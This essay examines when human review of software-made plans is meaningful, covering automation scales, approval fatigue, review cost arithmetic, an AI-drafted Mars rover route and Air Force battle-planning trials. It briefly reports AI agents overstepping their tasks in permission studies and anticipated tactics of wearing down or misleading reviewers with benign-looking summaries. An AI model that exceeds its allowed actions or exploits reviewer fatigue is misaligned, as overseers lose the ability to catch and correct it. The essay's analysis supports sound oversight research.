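# Human involvement in automated planning and the conditions for meaningful review

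## Planning loops, levels of human involvement and what a review is for

Automated planning is the use of software to work out which actions to take, in what order and with what resources. Software now drafts driving routes for Mars rovers, purchase orders for retailers, changes to computer code, trades in financial markets and options for military commanders, all of which people used to write themselves. Some organisations have a person check every plan before it runs. Some let plans run while a person watches, ready to stop them. Others let plans run immediately within fixed limits and look at the results afterwards.

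People who worry that software will make a serious mistake usually propose a human check, but this works only if the person can find the mistake. A review is meaningful when it can change the outcome, which requires a reviewer with the time, information, skill and authority to find an error and stop it. A reviewer who lacks one of these may still sign every plan, which adds cost and delay but little safety. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policymakers and developers almost automatically recommend a human overseer for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, and rarely ask whether anyone could oversee the system effectively.

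### The planning loop

A planning loop is the cycle of proposing a plan, approving it, carrying it out, observing the result and planning again. For example, a small shop might use software to reorder bottled water. At six each evening the software reads the day's sales and the stock count, forecasts demand for the coming week and drafts an order for 40 cases. The owner approves the draft, and the software sends it to a wholesaler, who accepts changes until ten o'clock and delivers two days later. Over the next three weeks the water sells or sits in the storeroom. Meanwhile, the software uses the latest figures to draft a new order each evening.

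The owner can step in at five points:

- before any draft exists, by setting a goal and limits (never run out, never spend more than $2,000 a week);
- when the draft appears, by checking the figures behind it and changing 40 cases to 25;
- at approval, by saying yes or no;
- between approval and ten o'clock, by cancelling;
- after delivery, by looking at what sold, correcting the stock count or changing the limits.

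An override is a change to the draft or a rejection of it. An override at seven in the evening costs the owner nothing, but if the owner discovers the same mistake three weeks later, the shop has already paid for the water and only future orders can be improved. The owner may also know something the software has no data on, such as a street festival next weekend, and the draft is the natural place to add it.

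AI agents repeat a shorter version of this cycle. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on such agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe how the model infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and uses it to choose the following step. One instruction can start many of these cycles within minutes. A person who approves the task at the start has therefore not approved the individual steps, many of which the model had not yet chosen.

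### Levels of human involvement

The best-known scale of human involvement comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels, from a person who does all the planning to a computer that does everything.

| Level | Who does what | Position of the person |
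|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person plans the whole job and hands it to the computer to carry out | In the loop |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | In the loop |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it | In the loop |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
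| 6 | The computer selects an action and notifies the person in time to stop it | On the loop |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Out of the loop |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job, and the program determines whether to report | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The program determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | Out of the loop |

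The right-hand column uses a simpler vocabulary. A person is in the loop when nothing runs until they approve it, and on the loop when plans run unless they stop them. People are out of the loop when plans run without anyone approving or watching each one; they set goals and limits beforehand and look at results afterwards. If the person falls asleep, the plan waits at level 5, where they are in the loop, but goes ahead at level 6, where they are on the loop.

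Level 6 covers a wide range of situations. In the 1978 wording, the person hears of the action in plenty of time to stop it. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, in which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, gives the person a restricted time to veto. That could mean four hours or four seconds, and four seconds leaves no room to think. The scale also centres on the decision to start. A supervisor who watches a plan run all afternoon and can halt it is on the loop, even if the software began without approval.

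The larger change in the same 2000 paper was to split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which designers can automate to a different degree. In the shop, the tills gather the sales figures and the software forecasts demand, both without human involvement. Choosing the order quantity is at level 5 because the owner must approve it, and sending the order is fully automatic. The owner is therefore in the loop for the decision but not for the analysis. If the forecast is wrong and the owner sees only the forecast, approval offers little protection.

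Zhu and Cai's grading of authority includes reversibility, which the ten levels leave out. Their range runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action that changes the world. Reversibility matters because an action needs a less careful check beforehand if someone can undo it later.

The meaning of the loop phrases varies widely. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a person in the loop directly controls the system, which would exclude a shop owner who only approves drafts. Mitchell and colleagues describe a much broader use, in which even people who label data for a system count as humans in the loop. They trace the phrase to separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the action; and machine learning, where the human's responses become training material. Legislators have added their own definitions.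 Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system has a human in the loop unless they are also told what the human can stop, and when.

### Speed, interrogation and guardrails

Three features of the planning loop affect how good the check is, so the person's position on the scale is not enough to determine it.

Speed involves two quantities. The decision window is the time between a plan's proposal and the last moment at which someone can stop or change it. The feedback delay is the time between carrying out a plan and learning whether it worked. In the shop, the window is four hours and the delay is about three weeks. A change to a computer program can have a long window and a short delay, since it may wait days for a colleague's approval and then fail its tests within minutes of running.

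A short window limits what a reviewer can do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial process control, described how operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must act at once has no time for this and decides on minimal information. Bainbridge concluded that the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds has to be automatic, whatever the cost, and that nobody should build the plant if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slower failures, the system can shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. Where it is not, as with an aircraft in flight, highly practised manual responses can gain time.

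When feedback is slow, a planning error can repeat many times before anyone notices it. Suppose the shop's software has the wrong figure for how fast water sells and orders too much every night. If the surplus becomes obvious only after three weeks, the shop has already placed 21 bad orders. The delay also makes it harder for the reviewer to learn. Bainbridge observed that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it was effective, so an owner who never connects tonight's approval with next month's full storeroom doesn't get better at reviewing orders.

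Interrogating a plan means questioning it before approval, by checking its data and assumptions, simulating it or comparing it with alternatives. The owner could compare the stock count with the shelves, or ask what the order would be if the coming week were cold. Some plans allow much more of this than others. Bainbridge argued that a person's ability to check is severely limited when the computer works faster than the person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. The person then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, there is little reason to trust even that judgement. Bainbridge's remedy was to have the computer use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically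 less efficient. Designers who sell speed therefore have a reason not to adopt it.

Guardrails are limits or automatic checks that apply to a plan or action whatever its author intended. A hard limit is a guardrail that the person or program giving the order cannot override. If the wholesaler's system rejects any order above 200 cases, it will reject an order for 4,000. A soft warning is an alert that the person can dismiss, such as a box noting that the order is ten times the usual size. For AI agents, guardrails usually sit in what Zhu and Cai call the harness, the software around the model that handles permissions, spending limits and approval prompts. Guardrails need almost no decision window, which is why automated trading, the best-known planning loop that runs automatically, relies on limits instead of approval. But guardrails catch only what they are set to check, so a limit of 200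 cases would allow an order for 150 cases that nobody will buy.

### Why reviewers miss faults

Even with enough time and a readable plan, people let faulty proposals through. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It can affect even a rested, conscientious reviewer making a single decision. Mitchell and colleagues list a related bias, anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's answer when they see it before forming their own. The shop owner who reads "40 cases" before looking at the shelves is less able to judge that number than one who looks at the shelves first.

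Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability of agent systems, because users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers who try to tire reviewers or who give them harmless-looking summaries.

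*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports are not a random sample of agent use, so these figures do not give a failure rate. They do suggest that too many prompts and uninformative prompts both lead people to approve everything by default.

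*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of three permission designs, in which 113 people each supervised a simulated day of agent actions under one design. One design let users write their own rules in advance, including rules to ask them case by case. Under that design, 148 actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead, and users had personally approved 133 of them when prompted before the action ran. Fatigue is probably not the main explanation, because these users saw fewer prompts for such actions than people under the other designs did. The paper mentions fatigue only as something that could add to the problem in longer use.

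A person who approves an agent's request quickly may still be overseeing it carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' permission requests. Practitioners varied their scrutiny with the risk of the action, their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had. Many shifted their effort to setting limits beforehand, watching the work as it happened or reviewing it afterwards. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a similar pattern in Anthropic's usage data, where experienced users approve automatically more often and also interrupt more often. A log of approvals looks much the same whether the person was attentive or not. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating a run of approvals as a stable preference, since it may be a result of fatigue.

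Bainbridge's ironies concern a slower process, in which automation erodes the skills that operators still need. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks, including stepping in when the system fails. Stepping in takes more skill than average, but skills decay without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may now be inexperienced. People are also bad at watching. Citing studies of vigilance from 1950, Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may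 need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge was writing about continuous processes, which operators must monitor for changes. Reviewers of discrete plans have one advantage, because each plan is presented to them when it needs review. They are still largely subject to the same loss of skill. A purchasing manager who has not drafted an order in five years has little to compare the software's draft with. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's studies, some of them early, and the mechanism is better established than the size of the effect.

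### What a review is worth

People ask for reviews to catch faults, to add knowledge that the software lacks, and to put a responsible person's name to a decision. Bainbridge mentioned another reason, that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. A signature alone can provide the name, but catching faults takes more than a signature. The value of catching faults can be calculated.

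The quantity that matters most is the catch rate, the share of seriously faulty plans that the check stops. A review pays for itself when

share of faulty plans × catch rate × loss avoided per fault > cost of checking + cost of delay + cost of good plans wrongly rejected

with every cost on the right counted per plan reviewed.

In an invented example, one plan in 1,000 is seriously faulty, and each fault that gets through costs $100,000. Review costs $20 per plan: $12 for the reviewer's time, $5 for the delay and $3 for good plans wrongly rejected (one good plan in 100, at $300 each). If the reviewer catches 15% of faults, the review saves 0.001 × 0.15 × $100,000 = $15 per plan, for a net loss of $5. If the reviewer catches 80%, it saves $80, for a net gain of $60. The break-even catch rate is 20%. The review procedure and the organisation chart would be the same in both cases.

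Manufacturers have used a simpler version of this calculation for decades. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a rule that the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. Under this rule, a manufacturer inspects every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspects none. With the figures above, the threshold is $20 / $100,000, or one in 5,000, so Deming's rule would recommend checking every plan. However, the rule assumes that inspection always finds the defect, which can be corrected for by dividing the threshold by the catch rate. A catch rate of 80% raises the threshold only to one in 4,000, which doesn't change the recommendation, but a catch rate of 15% raises it to one in 750, and the rule would then recommend checking none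 of the plans.

By the same formula, review saves less as planning software improves. If faults fall from one plan in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a reviewer who catches 80% of them saves only $8 per plan, against a cost of $20, and even a perfect reviewer would save only $10. If Bainbridge is right, the catch rate will also fall, because the reviewer sees fewer faults and gets less practice. Better software can therefore make a review no longer worth its cost, even if nobody decides to weaken it. Guardrails also reduce the savings from review, because they limit the loss from each fault. If a hard limit holds the damage from any fault to $20,000, the 80% reviewer in the original example saves $16 per plan, which is less than the review costs.

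A fair test also compares the person with the alternatives. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a human and an automatic detector, based on each one's misses and false alarms, the prior probability of failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If an automatic check costing $1 per plan catches half the faults in the example, the human reviewer sees only the other half. A reviewer who catches 80% of those saves $40 per plan, so the review is still worth having; at 15%, it saves $7.50. This assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching the faults the automatic check missed as at catching the rest, which is generous because the missed faults are likely to be subtle.

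Sheridan and Parasuraman acknowledge that expected value is not the only possible criterion. A company that one fault could bankrupt may sensibly pay for a review that loses money on average, and many people will not put a price on a human life. The inputs are also uncertain. Baudin calls Deming's rule logically unimpeachable but notes that the cost of a defect is mostly damage to reputation, which is hard to quantify. The catch rate is even harder to determine from ordinary records, because they include the faults a reviewer stopped but only some of those that got through, and those only after the feedback delay. To measure it directly, someone has to plant faulty plans among the good ones and count how many the reviewer finds.

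## A Mars rover route planned by AI and checked before it was sent

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's rover Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars, following routes that an AI model had drafted. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA, describes them in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) as the first drives on another world that AI planned. Engineers checked and corrected the routes before sending them, so they were in the loop, and they had better conditions for review than most people who approve plans made by software.

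### How people normally plan a drive

Rover planners draft candidates for long routes by hand from high-resolution orbital images, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). For the ground just ahead, they study the rover's images and readings. They then lay out the drive as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. These are usually no more than 100 metres apart, to keep the rover clear of hazards. The planners also set safety limits for the drive, including no-go zones, a time limit and a maximum wheel slip.

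Mars is too far away for drivers on Earth to steer a rover live. A radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to travel one way, depending on where the two planets are (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). For the December drives it took about 20 minutes. The drive of 10 December lasted two and a half hours, and the rover averaged about 1.6 metres a minute. If a driver on Earth had spotted a hazard through the rover's cameras, the picture would already have been 20 minutes old, and a command to stop would have taken another 20 minutes to arrive. In those 40 minutes the rover would have moved about 65 metres.

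In practice, the team therefore has to make its decisions before the rover starts to move, and it learns how the drive went only after the rover sends back its data. The team still has enough time to work carefully. In 2022, Vandi Verma, a roboticist at JPL, described how the team writes and reviews commands in a single planning day, even for a drive that will run over three Martian days.

### How the model drafted the route

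The model was Claude, made by the company Anthropic, which can interpret images as well as text. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that a single prompt was not enough. JPL's engineers first gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and supplied them through Claude Code, a tool for software developers. The model then worked through five steps:

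1. It analysed orbital images from HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, together with slope data from digital elevation models, which are maps of the terrain's height.
2. It identified the features that matter to a driver, such as bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints.
4. It criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints.
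5. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that NASA developed for an earlier pair of Mars rovers.

The fourth step, in which the model rereads its draft, is a limited check because the model is still using the same images. It may notice a waypoint too close to a visible boulder, but no number of revisions will reveal a hazard that the images don't show.

According to the caption of NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, a map of the second drive, the mission's rover drivers determined the first stretch of the route using images the rover had taken of the surface ahead. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) therefore overstates the AI's role in describing the route as "planned and executed entirely" by a vision language model. JPL's announcement, which refers to a route made without the input of human route planners, also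 seems inconsistent with the caption.

### Questioning the route in simulation

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are quantities the rover reports about itself, such as the current in a motor. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also confirmed the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way. The team uses this simulation every day, so the engineers did not have to create a new test for the AI's work.

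Simulation is a good way to check a plan because it shows what the commands would do in a form that a person can judge. Few people could read a file of coordinates and notice that the rover will finish a turn tilted on a slope, but a simulation will show the tilt. The number of variables is a poor guide to how thorough the test is, however, because the results depend on the terrain data. If the map shows firm ground where there is soft sand, the simulated rover will cross it easily, and all 500,000 variables may look normal.

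People can also use a simulator to explore plans that nobody has proposed yet. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary mission modelled on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice on the Moon. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Its speed is uncertain, partly because the low sun interferes with its cameras when it drives in certain directions. A planning program chooses the route, and a language model runs it at the scientists' request and explains the results in their vocabulary.

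The planner's original route took 20.15 hours before any detours for surveying. The researchers then questioned it in several ways:

- They simulated the route 200 times with randomly varying speeds, and 99.5% of the runs finished within 24 hours.
- They added two places to visit, which raised the time to 21.7 hours.
- They forced the rover to visit the sites in a different order, which took 24.45 hours and broke the limit.

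A scientist who wonders why the rover doesn't go to another site first can therefore see the disadvantages of that choice. By contrast, the published accounts of the Perseverance drives describe tests of one route and no comparison with alternatives.

The explanations are less dependable than the simulations. When GPT-5.4 served as the assistant and another language model, Opus 4.8, graded it, 90.9% of its responses were faithful to the planner's outputs, compared with 26.7% when GPT-5.4 answered without tools or documents. When the two models swapped roles, the figure for the assistant with tools and documents fell to 65.3%. Even at 90.9%, about one response in eleven could mislead a reviewer about the plan. Faithfulness to the planner also doesn't guarantee truth, since an assistant can accurately explain a route based on a bad map.

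### What the ground-level images added

JPL's engineers also compared the route with photographs Perseverance had taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. According to Anthropic, they found that only minor changes were needed. The one change it describes was in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly, and the rover drivers chose to split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

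Sand can trap a rover. In 2009 Perseverance's predecessor Spirit became stuck in soft ground, and months of effort failed to free it. No one knows whether Claude's original route would have caused trouble in the corridor, because Perseverance drove only the corrected version. The change shows that the reviewers could improve the plan, but not that they prevented a loss.

JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but Anthropic says that the AI had not seen the ground-level images that planners regularly use. Both statements can be true if JPL meant only the orbital images and slope data. The difference matters because the reviewers' advantage came from having the ground-level images.

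Suppose a model overlooks ten hazards over many routes, four because it misreads the orbital images and six because the images do not show them. A reviewer who has only the same images can find at most four of the ten, however skilled and careful. A reviewer who also has photographs from the ground may find some of the other six. Simulation would not reveal those six if its terrain map came from the same orbital images.

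Fresh evidence also lets reviewers get around one of Bainbridge's ironies, that people cannot check a computer that weighs more factors than they can. To check the route, the rover drivers needed to look at the corridor from another angle and know what sand ripples can do to a rover, but they did not need to repeat Claude's analysis of the orbital images.

JPL could presumably give the model the ground-level images next time. That may well be worth doing, since the first draft would probably improve, but the reviewers would then have less information that the planner lacked. The images also show the ground near the rover much better than ground 200 metres away or behind a rise, so checking a route against them is likely to be less effective further along the drive.

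### Guardrails on board

Once the rover was moving, people on Earth could no longer correct it in time. It was protected by AutoNav, the self-driving software that Perseverance had used since long before the December test. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how the rover photographs the terrain as it drives, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots its own course from one waypoint to the next. The rover has covered more than 90% of its total distance this way. In December, Claude proposed the waypoints and AutoNav plotted the course between them, as it does when people choose the waypoints.

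People also limit where AutoNav can drive. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Hightails It to Martian Delta*, on ordinary drives they mark obstacles such as possible sand traps and draw "keep out" and "keep in" zones. NASA's map of the second December drive shows keep-in zones along the route, and AutoNav may pick paths only inside them. The planners can redraw the zones, but only before a drive.

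The same map shows the path the wheels would have taken if the rover had followed the AI's waypoints and the path it actually took, which the team reconstructed from data sent back afterwards. The two were likely to differ somewhat, because people had set the opening stretch and AutoNav steers around obstacles it finds. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* animates the drive and shows the other paths AutoNav evaluated from moment to moment. Rover planners use such replays to understand why the software chose one path over another. Because the replays are made after the drive, they can inform only later drives.

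AutoNav is weakest on sand. It looks for paths that are safe given the shape of the ground, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape does not fully capture how a vehicle will interact with the surface, including whether it will slip. A smooth patch of sand can look safe. The planners' limit on wheel slip offers some protection, but only after the wheels have begun to slip. The one correction that Anthropic describes therefore dealt with a hazard that AutoNav was poorly suited to catch. A reviewer who had spent the same time looking for large boulders would have added less, since AutoNav is good at avoiding those.

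### Why a full review is affordable here

Nobody can go to Mars to pull a rover out of the sand, so a mistake could end Perseverance's mission, which NASA has just extended to roughly the end of 2028. The team also prepares only about one drive a day, so it does not face the hundreds of prompts that wear down people who supervise coding agents. With so much at stake in each plan, a day of expert checking can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds a serious fault.

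AI might save time on drafting. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that the engineers expect it to cut route planning time in half. This is a forecast by people involved in the project, and JPL's announcement doesn't include it. The forecast also doesn't include how much of the remaining time would go to review. If drafting becomes much faster and checking doesn't, checking will look like the bottleneck, and managers will have a reason to shorten it.

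Anthropic lists less time spent on training as another benefit, but less training could cause the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The rover drivers who corrected the corridor plan routes themselves, and the 2024 paper on long-range mobility notes that crews got better at predicting how drives would go as they gained experience. JPL could preserve that experience by having reviewers plan some drives from scratch.

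Two successful drives are weak evidence of how often such routes would fail. If one AI-drafted route in 20 contained a fault serious enough to strand the rover, two drives would still both succeed about 90% of the time, even with no review. JPL and Anthropic have not published how often the simulation or the engineers catch faulty routes, which they could measure safely by planting some in the digital twin.

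NASA does not appear to have announced another AI-planned drive in 2026. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that the agency was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, which may refer to the December drives. JPL's October article on the distance record still describes rover planners on Earth as choosing the waypoints.

The rover's schedule now depends less on human approval than its route does. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the ground team used to fix the times of the rover's activities in advance, but since October 2023 an onboard planner has adjusted them based on current conditions and how long each activity actually takes. It makes sense to give up approval of the schedule first, because a poor schedule usually wastes time or energy, whereas a poor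 route can lose the rover.

Perseverance is also becoming able to drive farther without a check from Earth. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) describes how the rover crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, working out the details of a route that planners had mapped only in general terms. Long autonomous drives were limited partly because the rover gradually lost track of its exact position until people on Earth located it again. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* describes new onboard software that matches the rover's images to orbital maps. Its developers say the rover can now drive potentially unlimited distances without help from Earth in fixing its position. Planners may still approve every route, but each approval would then cover more ground that nobody has seen up close.

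## US Air Force experiments in which software proposed battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force tested software that could produce thousands of options in an hour for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. These managers may have only minutes to spend on a plan, while the engineers who checked Perseverance's route could spend a day on one.

Military planners call a candidate plan a course of action. It is a sequence of actions meant to achieve the commander's goal, and the commander can accept, change or reject it. For example, a bomber might be able to approach a target from several directions. Each approach is a separate course of action because it carries different risks and needs different support, such as refuelling aircraft or attacks on air defences.

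### How the experiments worked

The Air Force called the experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, and held three in 2025. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. Battle managers first worked through a simulated operation with their usual tools to set a baseline, while software developers watched. The developers then had two weeks to write tools and try them in similar scenarios, with feedback from the battle managers. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part in both the second and third experiments.

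Each experiment covered one small part of a battle manager's job. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. One decision is whether an object should become a target. The next, tested in DASH 2, is which available weapon suits it best. The battle manager then works out the actions needed for the attack, which was the task in DASH 3.

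The Air Force measured how many options people and software produced, how quickly they produced them and how good the options were. For DASH 3, it reported quality as the share of options that were "viable and tactically valid". The public accounts don't specify who judged the options or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Judges who knew could have unintentionally rated the software's options more harshly or more leniently.

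### DASH 2: the 400-fold speed difference

In DASH 2, in July 2025, people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned these figures into a speed per option:

- people: 16 × 60 seconds / 3 options = 320 seconds per option
- software: 8 seconds / 10 options = 0.8 seconds per option
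- ratio: 320 / 0.8 = 400

The ratio is so large partly because the software produced more options. The software delivered a set of options 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a figure of 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The public accounts don't explain the difference.

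None of these ratios includes the time needed to check the options. If a battle manager spent one minute on each of the software's ten options, the whole process would take just over ten minutes, which is still faster than 16 minutes but less than twice as fast.

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on Ohlund's team, said that not all of the options were completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The commander of the squadron that hosts the experiments told DefenseScoop that some tools had gone wrong because the Air Force had not given them weather data, which a person would consider automatically. As with the rover, a reviewer could help by having information the software lacked. But a reviewer who didn't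 think about the weather would see nothing wrong with such an option.

Overall, the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. One flaw therefore caused roughly two-thirds of that tool's faulty recommendations. Unless reviewers recognise such a pattern, they may approve the same mistake repeatedly. Recognising it also lets them have the tool corrected, which is far more useful than rejecting the faulty options one by one.

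### DASH 3: the best tool against people under stress

The third experiment, in September 2025, brought in Canadian and British personnel and set harder problems. Some were standard Air Force tasks, such as planning an airstrike, and others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The judges considered 97% of the best tool's options viable, but only 48% of the human ones.

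This compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance, and the Air Force did not publish figures for the other tools. Ohlund gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of weapon performance, and people often forgot or misremembered it.

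The winning company had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. Its 97% therefore reflects both its software and a great deal of careful human preparation, which a unit in combat may not have time to repeat. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

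DASH 3 also did not establish whether the tools could handle weather. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. An option could also count as viable without being ready to approve. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

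### Too many options to check

In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem. If a person needs one minute to check each, then

6,000 options × 1 minute = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours.

If checking one option takes a minute, it would take 100 people to check one company's output within an hour. A single battle manager facing 20 problems in that hour would have three minutes for each, enough to check three of 300 options. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and finding a subtle error may take longer.

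Nobody needs to check every option, because a commander will carry out only a few and a faulty one does no harm if it is never used. Having many options is also useful. Ohlund argues that they keep alternatives open as the situation changes. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a space sensor might do the job without endangering a crew. However, a commander can benefit from 300 options only if something narrows them to a manageable number, and whatever does this strongly influences the decision.

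Ranking is the simplest method. The tools in DASH 2 ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the current situation, and often gave reasons. To rank options, software has to make trade-offs. For example, it may have to weigh the benefit of an earlier strike against the added danger to a refuelling aircraft. The commander sees the resulting order but may not see how much weight each factor received. Ranking also can't account for information the software lacks. If it has no weather data, the top three options may all use infrared weapons on a cloudy day, and comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem.

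Software can also filter out options that cross a threshold, such as a maximum risk to aircrew. This shortens the list quickly, but the commander should decide how much risk to accept. If a programmer sets the threshold, the commander may never learn that a riskier plan had a much better chance of success.

Automatic feasibility checks reject options that break a stated rule, for instance because an aircraft would run out of fuel. Such a check could have caught the infrared error if someone had written a rule about cloud and supplied the forecast. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, uses a related method in which a language model grades each proposed course of action against criteria written by experts, including whether it recognises the necessary constraints and keeps to the permitted actions. Software could apply such criteria to all 6,000 options, but it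 would miss any problem the experts hadn't listed.

These checks will also reject some good options. They can usually be strict anyway, because losing 30 good options out of 300 still leaves plenty. The loss matters more if the checks consistently reject an unusual type of plan, such as one using the space sensor that Mucheberger had not considered.

Another approach is to group similar options, since 300 solutions may be variations on five ideas. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), a study of software for ground combat, found that in some scenarios such analysis can be fast enough to help during an operation, but it did not determine how best to group the results for the person deciding. If that person sees only one example from each group, they may miss a fault that only some of the group's options have.

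Commanders could partly protect themselves by asking which rules removed options, how many each rule removed and what a few of the rejected plans looked like. The Air Force's designers have so far emphasised reducing the operator's workload. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the 52-decision model, told DefenseScoop that the software would work "behind the glass", mostly unseen by the battle manager.

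### Whether people who plan poorly under pressure can check well

After DASH 2, General Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure plans were viable. DASH 3 gives some reason to doubt how well this would work. Fewer than half of the options people produced under pressure were viable, and the same people might not notice when the software's options weren't viable. A reviewer who has forgotten a missile's range can't tell that a plan exceeds it, and someone with no experience of electronic warfare will struggle to judge a plan that depends on jamming.

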